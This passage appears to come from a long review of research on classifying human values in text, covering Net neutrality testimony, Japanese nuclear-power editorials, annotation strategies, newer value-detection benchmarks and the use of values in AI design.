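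The pooled scores are nearly the same, 0.716 for the model and 0.722 for the annotator. A test of the difference gave z = 0.465, and Takayama and colleagues called the two "statistically indistinguishable". This does not show that they are equally good, because there may have been too little data to detect a difference. The sentences came from only 20 testimonies, so many shared a witness and provided less independent information than the same number of sentences from different witnesses would have. To show equivalence, the team would have had to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then show that the true difference was very likely smaller.

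Differences on individual values also cancel out in the pooled scores. The model did better on justice, and slightly better on freedom and social order, while the annotator did better on wealth, innovation and honor.

Cheng's labels were the standard for both the model and the second annotator, which gave the model an advantage. It had learned from thousands of her decisions, including any personal habits, while the second annotator had to apply the written definitions. Takayama and colleagues acknowledged this and therefore did not treat human performance as an upper limit. The model's higher score on justice, the value on which the two people agreed least, shows that it matched Cheng's labels more closely than the second annotator did, not that it recognised justice better. If Cheng found justice more readily in one side's arguments, the model would tend to learn that too, and its F1 would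 rise as a result. Scoring both against a third person's labels, or against labels that two annotators had agreed on after discussion, would have been fairer.

The model clearly failed to identify honor, finding about one in eleven of the sentences that Cheng had labelled with it, while the annotator found more than half. Takayama and colleagues attributed this to the small number of examples. The way people express honor may also be a reason. Their examples of values expressed through a whole sentence or through context include two honor sentences, and the model cannot handle either kind of expression.

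Content analysis compares how often groups invoke a value, so the balance between missed and wrongly added labels matters as much as F1. Dividing recall by precision gives the number of labels assigned relative to Cheng's. By this measure, the model assigned 13 per cent fewer labels than Cheng overall and 17 per cent fewer for wealth, while the second annotator assigned 19 per cent more for wealth. A comparison between supporters and opponents could still be valid if the undercounting affected both sides equally. In a project report, Ishita describes an evaluation based on the distribution of values across groups and concludes that the model's output is usable for content analysis if there is enough training data, but gives no figures.

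### How many testimonies people must label

A classifier is more useful the more hand labelling it saves. Ishita and others examined this in 2015 by training classifiers on between one and 51 testimonies and testing them on 51 others. When the SVM was trained on a single testimony, its F1 for wealth ranged from 0.011 to 0.463, depending on which testimony was drawn. With 30 testimonies, it reached at least 85 per cent of the score it got with the full training set on every value except honor, where it reached half.

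Naive Bayes needed fewer examples than the SVM but stopped improving sooner. Ishita's dissertation describes the SVM as better at every training-set size for every value except honor, but its figures for ten training testimonies also put naive Bayes ahead on wealth, social order and justice. A researcher who can label only ten documents might therefore choose naive Bayes. For all these figures, the classifiers were tested on more testimony about Net neutrality, not on a new topic.

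### The values dictionary

Fleischmann and colleagues reported a classifier that gives social scientists a simple list of which words invoke which values, which neither an SVM nor the latent value model provides. Takayama developed it as a "values dictionary", in which each word stem or pair of adjacent stems has a fixed entry listing its values, if any. "Market", "markets" and "marketing" share an entry. The program looks up the words of a sentence and assigns the sentence all the values it finds. An entry for a pair, such as "financial market", replaces the entries for its two words.

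There are too many possible dictionaries to try them all, so the program searches by simulated annealing. It starts by giving each word the values that most often accompany it in the training sentences, then makes small changes and checks whether the dictionary reproduces Cheng's labels better. For example, it might start with both wealth and social order for "financial" and later drop social order. Simulated annealing programs generally also accept some changes that make the results worse, often at first and rarely later, so that they do not get stuck with a dictionary that only a larger change could improve.

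Fleischmann and colleagues compared the dictionary's F1 of 0.711 with the SVM's 0.707. The SVM's figure covers all six values; without honor, it is 0.717. The researchers left honor out of their analysis of the words but did not specify whether the dictionary's figure includes it. If it does, the dictionary did slightly better than the SVM; if not, it did slightly worse. Either way, it scored below the latent value model, which reached 0.725 with honor and 0.737 without, so using the readable dictionary meant giving up a little accuracy.

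Fleischmann and Cheng then separately sorted the single words listed for each of the five remaining values into themes, and Fleischmann reconciled the two versions. They arrived at 19 distinct themes. The freedom words fell into six:

- choice ("liberty", "open", "unfettered")
- restriction ("barrier", "censorship", "gatekeeper")
- centralization ("consolidation", "bundle")
- decentralization ("dissemination")
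- private sector ("competition", "duopoly")
- public sector ("democracy", "king")

Four of the five values had themes in opposed pairs, which Fleischmann and colleagues called value conflicts. They paired fairness with unfairness and censorship with openness under justice, and riches with poverty and buyer with seller under wealth. They also paired the private sector with the public sector under freedom, social order and wealth. The fifth value, innovation, had five themes with no opposites, which were innovator, technology, creativity, evolution and entrepreneur.

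Some of these pairs of opposites result from the labelling rules. Annotators marked freedom whether a witness celebrated it or complained of losing it, so words for choice and words for restriction were both bound to appear. The definition of freedom also includes competition, and the definition of justice includes correcting injustice. The opposites show the range of words people use to invoke a value, but do not by themselves show that witnesses disagreed about it. Fleischmann and colleagues suggested that innovation lacks opposites because Americans historically embrace it, and added that this would need testing in other countries. A simpler explanation is that the definition of innovation covers only the creation of new things, not obstacles to it.

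Fleischmann and Cheng discarded 38 of the 70 words in the dictionary's freedom list as junk, including "edit" and "greatly", because they fitted no theme. Some of these words are probably associated with freedom only by chance in the 102 documents, and a dictionary that relies on them may do worse on another debate. The themes also only partly explain how the program assigned freedom, because it used all 70 words and the themes cover only 32.

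## Nuclear-power editorials, later research and value-sensitive AI

The team's second case was the Japanese debate over nuclear power after the March 2011 earthquake damaged the Fukushima Daiichi plant. They studied editorials from the *Mainichi Shimbun*, a national daily. Editorials present the newspaper's own arguments, whereas news reports mostly relate events and other people's statements. For the Net neutrality work, Cheng had picked every document by hand, and more than four in five sentences invoked some value. Researchers using a newspaper archive can't expect the documents to be already selected or values to appear in so many sentences.

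A search for the Japanese words for "nuclear power plant" and "nuclear power" found 750 editorials from 2011 to 2016, many of which mentioned the subject only in passing. After a two-page outline in 2017, Ishita, Fukuda and colleagues divided the work into three stages, each with its own classifier, in *Toward Three-Stage Automation of Annotation for Human Values* (2019). The first selects the on-topic editorials, the second separates sentences that express values from sentences of fact, and the third identifies the values present.

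### Finding the relevant editorials and sentences

A social scientist and an information scientist sorted 448 of the editorials by hand and judged 239 to be on topic. According to Ishita's dissertation, an editorial had to deal with the Fukushima disaster or government policy related to it. Editorials about restarting another plant were off topic if they did not mention Fukushima, as were editorials about an election in which nuclear power was a side issue. The annotators discussed their disagreements and revised the written rules after each of ten rounds, but from the fourth round on their kappa stayed between 0.43 and 0.54, which is only moderate agreement for a task that did not yet involve identifying values.

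For the second stage, the annotators divided the 762 sentences of 28 editorials into value sentences and fact sentences. For example, they counted "There are 54 nuclear power plants along the coastline" as a fact sentence and a sentence calling transparency the most important issue in choosing new policies as a value sentence. An SVM found 94 per cent of the value sentences with a precision of 0.81, for an F1 of 0.867.

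That score is less impressive than it looks, because 578 of the 762 sentences were value sentences. A program that called every sentence a value sentence would have a precision of 0.76, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.863. Judging by the published figures, the SVM correctly excluded roughly 50 of the 184 fact sentences but also excluded about 36 value sentences.

Yeste and Rosso later tested a similar filter on a much larger collection, with eight broad groups of values arranged in four pairs. When they scored only the sentences that passed the filter, F1 for the easiest pair rose from 0.58 to 0.77. But on the full test set, F1 for the filtered and unfiltered systems differed by no more than 0.01 for any pair. They attribute this to accumulated errors, because later stages cannot recover a sentence that the filter has wrongly discarded.

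### Eight values for a nuclear debate

For the third stage, Ishita and colleagues replaced the six Net neutrality values with a set of eight. They took these from the two sides of four contrasts that they expected to matter in a crisis: results versus feelings and integrity, social order versus individual choice, safety versus wealth, and benefit to society versus self-enhancement.

Ishita and Toru Oga, a social scientist at Kyushu University, labelled 120 on-topic editorials (3,312 sentences) in six rounds of 20. After each round they discussed their differences and agreed on a final set of labels, the adjudicated annotations. The table gives the average kappa before discussion across all six rounds, and the share of sentences that carried each label after discussion in rounds two to five.

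| Value | What the label covers | Mean kappa | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth | Money, resources, profit and business | 0.61 | 13% |
| Safety | Freedom from danger or fear, prevention of accidents | 0.57 | 33% |
| Social order | Rules, social responsibility, decisions by governments | 0.43 | 72% |
| Intention | Feelings, empathy, sincerity, moral principle | 0.42 | 9% |
| Human welfare | Benefits to society as a whole | 0.40 | 10% |
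| Freedom | Individual choice, absence of interference | 0.20 | under 3% |
| Consequence | Judgement by results, targets or long-term prospects | 0.16 | 44% |
| Personal welfare | Personal needs, growth and self-actualization | 0.09 | under 3% |

Consequence is the most troubling of these, because it was common and the annotators barely agreed on it. One annotator explained that identifying it required interpreting a whole sentence, while specific words were enough to signal wealth or intention. Five rounds of discussion did not help much, and kappa for consequence was still only 0.18 in the sixth round. The problem with social order is that its definition includes political decisions by governments. These editorials are largely about government policy, so the label applies to most sentences and does little to distinguish them.

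Freedom was almost absent from the nuclear-power editorials, although supporters of Net neutrality had invoked it in a third of their sentences. Personal welfare was also almost absent, which left two of the four planned contrasts with almost nothing on one side. The researchers had worked out the contrasts by reasoning in advance, and a list made that way can miss what writers actually appeal to.

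The need for a second list suggests that the team can reuse its procedure on a new subject, but not its list or trained classifier. The six Net neutrality values have no label for safety, which Ishita and Oga found in a third of the sentences. Even the three value names that the lists share differ somewhat in meaning. Freedom, for instance, included the encouragement of competition in the Net neutrality work but not in the nuclear work. Each new debate therefore needs a new list, new written rules and another batch of hand-labelled sentences, so the effort of labelling matters a great deal.

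### Two labels for one sentence, or one label each for two

A project that can pay for 2,000 annotations can have two people label the same 1,000 sentences and settle their differences, which gives better labels, or have each person label a different 1,000 sentences, which gives twice as many. In the on-topic task, single labels produced the better classifier at first, but adjudicated labels produced the better one late in the process.

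Ishita and colleagues repeated the comparison for the six values with enough examples. They trained SVMs on growing numbers of sentences from rounds two to five and tested them against the adjudicated labels of the 540 sentences in round six, averaging the results over 100 random orderings. They counted each adjudicated label as two annotations. The differences below are averages across all training sizes, and a positive figure means that adjudicated labels did better.

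| Value | Difference in F1 | Better choice | Difficulty, according to the annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence | +0.09 | Adjudicated throughout | Hard |
| Social order | +0.02 | Adjudicated throughout | Hard |
| Safety | −0.01 | Single at first, adjudicated later | Medium |
| Intention | −0.03 | Single throughout | Easy |
| Human welfare | −0.05 | Single at first, adjudicated later | Medium |
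| Wealth | −0.09 | Single throughout | Easy |

(One sentence of the paper names safety and human welfare as the values for which single labels always won. Its table and the discussion that follows show that intention and wealth are meant.)

The label counts may explain why the results differ. Working alone, the two annotators assigned consequence to 35 and 31 per cent of the training sentences, but after discussion they assigned it to 44 per cent. A classifier trained on either person's labels would learn to assign consequence too rarely. For wealth, discussion raised the share only from 12 to 13 per cent, so having a second person label the same sentences added little, while labelling new sentences supplied more examples of a fairly rare value.

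Ishita and colleagues concluded that single annotation suits values with few positive examples. The evidence is thin, since it comes from six values and one pair of annotators. The most common values were also the hardest and the ones that discussion changed most, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these factors. It also left out the time spent on discussion, and so understated the effort adjudication takes.

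A researcher starting on a new value does not know in advance which pattern it will follow. Fukuda, Ishita and colleagues (2021), in *Automating the Choice Between Single or Dual Annotation for Classifier Training*, a paper without Fleischmann, proposed letting a program decide as the labelling proceeds. At each step it has four options: either annotator can label a new sentence, or either can give a second opinion on a sentence that the other has labelled, followed by discussion if they differ. The program scores each option by how much it has improved the classifier so far:

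score = Σ w(t) × ΔF(t) / Σ w(t)

The sums cover the past steps at which the program chose that option. ΔF(t) is the change in F1 after step t, and the weight w(t) shrinks with age, falling to a tenth after 200 annotations. The program takes the highest-scoring option nine times out of ten and otherwise picks one at random, in case a neglected option has become worthwhile. In simulations on the same 120 editorials, it stayed close to the better of the two fixed strategies for five values and fell between them for wealth. However, it has to measure F1 after every annotation, which requires labelled test sentences.

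### Why the Kyushu group settled for partial automation

The debate over Fukushima will probably last as long as the plant's decommissioning and produce decades of text. Ishita (2023), in *Comprehensive research on content analysis and semi-automated content analysis for human values*, nevertheless argued against aiming for full automation. Social scientists cannot be expected to trust a result simply because a machine produced it, even if an engineer might want a program that draws up the list of values and labels every sentence perfectly. The project aimed to save researchers effort while preserving the quality of their analysis.

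One way to do that is to use a classifier to find a person's likely mistakes. In *Using Text Classification to Improve Annotation Quality by Improving Annotator Consistency* (2020), Ishita, Fukuda and colleagues had three people each judge whether 730 editorials from another newspaper, the *Yomiuri Shimbun*, were on topic. They trained a separate SVM on each person's decisions, leaving out one editorial at a time and predicting the decision on it. Each person then looked again at the editorials where their decision differed from the prediction.

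On average they rechecked 11 per cent of their decisions and changed 46 per cent of those, and 71 per cent of the changes matched the judgement of the experienced researcher who had trained them. Average kappa with that researcher rose from 0.70 to 0.75. The paper's original abstract and the 2023 report give 0.69 to 0.73, but a published correction replaced those figures. A recheck took about three minutes, compared with two for a first reading, so rechecking 11 per cent of the decisions added about 17 per cent to the time.

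In a further test, the experimenters falsely told two annotators that a classifier disagreed with decisions it had in fact confirmed. The annotators changed only 20 of 194 decisions, so they were not simply deferring to the machine. Letting the SVM overrule people automatically did not significantly improve on their first decisions. The improvement for one of the three annotators was also not significant. The whole experiment concerned topics, and values are harder to agree on. A classifier trained on inconsistent labels may be worse at spotting inconsistency.

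### Value detection with newer models

Most recent work has returned to Schwartz's theory of values, the later version of which divides values into 19 kinds. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026) describes the main collection of labelled sentences, ValueEval'24, which comes from news articles and political manifestos. Touché's *Human Value Detection 2024* (2024) used the collection for a competition, with about 3,000 texts in several European languages and a machine-translated English version. The labels also record whether a sentence presents a value as attained or constrained, a distinction that Fleischmann's annotators deliberately ignored.

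The winning system, a large transformer, had an average F1 of 0.39, compared with 0.24 for a basic transformer and 0.06 for random guessing. Its F1 was 0.63 for protecting nature and 0.00 for humility. Systems did much better at deciding whether a value was attained or constrained, with a best F1 of 0.83.

The latent value model's pooled F1 of 0.725 does not show that it was better than these systems, because it had to recognise only six values, in one debate, as labelled by one person. Touché also averages scores differently, giving every value equal weight, so humility counts as much as the most common value. Averaging the latent value model's six scores this way would lower its result to 0.66.

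Yeste and Rosso compared several kinds of classifier on the English version of the same collection. Giving the model the two preceding sentences brought small or inconsistent gains, although Takayama and colleagues had found that the value expressed in some sentences depended on context. Setting a separate cut-off for each value helped more, raising F1 by up to 0.05. In the team's first trials, Ishita had suspected that a single cut-off caused the excess labels.

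Yeste and Rosso also found that large language models did worse than transformers trained for the task. On the values grouped under "self-protection", for instance, the best language model scored 0.254 and the best single-stage transformer system scored 0.342. The language models they tested dated from 2024 and had at most ten billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest current models. In *EAVIT*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, a much larger model, on an earlier collection of short arguments. It scored between 0.52 and 0.58 without any training for the task, while a trained BERT transformer scored 0.41. Their own system, which scored 0.69, used a small trained model to decide the clear cases and sent only the doubtful values, about three per text, to GPT-4o with their definitions.

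All these scores are based on the assumption that each text has one correct set of labels. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) questioned that assumption in *Whose Values?*. They had 1,079 Americans rate how strongly posts on the social network X expressed each of the 19 values. Participants received some training, passed a short test and then rated 30 posts each, covering 5,211 posts in total. For every pair of people who rated the same post, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between their ratings, where 1 means the same order of values and 0 means no relation.

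| Comparison | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| One person with GPT-4o, no extra training | 0.17 |
| One person with another person | 0.20 |
| One person with the average of the others | 0.26 |
| One person with GPT-4o trained on consensus ratings | 0.29 |
| One person with a model adjusted to that person | 0.33 |

The measure tends to produce low agreement scores because most ratings were zero, so a small difference can reorder the whole list, and because it leaves out posts in which both people saw no values. The model trained on consensus ratings agreed with individuals better than they agreed with one another, which is unsurprising because averaging removes personal quirks. But some of the disagreement was systematic. For eight of the 19 values, how strongly people held the value predicted whether they saw it in a post. The adjusted model used each person's answers to 25 additional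 rating questions to account for such differences.

The Kyushu researchers handled disagreement in the opposite way. Fukuda and colleagues wrote that they were interested in "phenomena on which people can agree", and treated the label that two people reached by discussion as the right one. That makes sense for a researcher counting appeals to safety by a published rule, but less so for a program that filters a person's social media feed, where that person's own reading of a post may matter more than what two trained annotators would agree on.

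### Values drawn from the subject itself

Schwartz's list may cause some of the disagreement, as it did in Cheng's first trial. *Identifying Context-Specific Values via Hybrid Intelligence* (Liscio, Jonker and Murukannaiah, 2022) describes Axies, a method for drawing up a list of values from what people have written about one subject. A program shows an annotator one opinion at a time, always the one least like those already read, and the annotator writes down the values behind it. The program then finds the most similar entries in several annotators' lists, and the annotators decide together whether to merge them.

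Two groups of three people used Axies to make lists of values from Dutch surveys about COVID-19 rules and the switch to green energy. The lists included "mental health" for COVID-19 and "landscape preservation" for energy. Laypeople who labelled opinions with these lists applied the values more often, and agreed with each other more, than when they used Schwartz's values. Only a few of Schwartz's values had a clear counterpart on the new lists.

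This supports the team's decision to write a new list for nuclear power, but consequence and personal welfare failed even on a list made for one subject. The difference may be that Axies starts from the texts, while the researchers based the eight nuclear values on their own expectations. Ishita wrote in a dissertation that drawing up categories was "entirely manual" and hoped for tools to help with it. The later project tried one such tool, a topic model, which sorted 203 sentences that the project's classifier had given no value into four groups by wording. Ishita thought the typical words of each group might suggest new values, though people would still have to decide whether a group of words amounts to a value.

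A list of values made for one subject makes results harder to compare with those from other subjects. A researcher can tell whether safety is more prominent in editorials about reactors than in speeches about broadband only if the same definition of safety applies to both.

### Values in the design of AI

Fleischmann is the founding chair of Good Systems, a research programme on AI and society at the University of Texas at Austin. In *Designing AI Technologies that Benefit Society*, an essay marking the programme's launch, Fleischmann (2019) defined values in the same words as the text research. He defined good systems as partnerships between people and AI that address society's needs and values, and he emphasised conflicts between values. Most people value both privacy and security, he wrote, but they differ in how they would trade one against the other. Designers face similar choices between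 innovation and reliability, or between finishing on time and finishing properly.

In a 2026 interview, UT Austin's *We Chose the Right Problem*, Fleischmann said that to learn what people value, "first you go talk to the people". The example was a project on hand tools with built-in AI for skilled trade workers. Conversations with users drew attention to who would own and control the data. Since employers usually supply the tools, the team decided to make an attachment that workers could own themselves.

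Neither the essay nor the interview mentions text classifiers, so the only basis for linking them to Good Systems is the earlier papers, which proposed identifying values in text as an aid to design. The Net neutrality and nuclear lists of values also don't match Fleischmann's later interests very well. The Federation of American Scientists' short biography, *Kenneth R. Fleischmann*, gives transparency, trust and human agency as examples of the values he studies in AI, and none of these is a category on either list. According to UT Austin's *Cross-Cutting Themes*, the computer scientist Brad Knox's focus within Good Systems is AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in ways that reflect human values.

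A designer could still start by running a classifier on thousands of public comments about a proposed AI system to find which concerns come up, which groups raise them, and which passages a person should read. The designer would then need to know whose values these are, how much they matter to the people affected, and what to do when they conflict.

One sentence from the *Mainichi* editorials, in English translation, reports that a resolution called for putting safety measures ahead of cost in running the nuclear plant. Ishita and Oga labelled it social order, safety and wealth. The labels correctly identify the three values but omit the sentence's point that safety should come before wealth. They also do not show that this view is the resolution's, which the newspaper may or may not endorse. A program that added up such labels would count the sentence once for safety and once for wealth.

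Better classifiers could recover some of that information, and the labels for attained and constrained values are a start. But counting how often people invoke each value cannot show whether safety should outweigh cost. The counts also omit people who never write to a newspaper or testify at a hearing.
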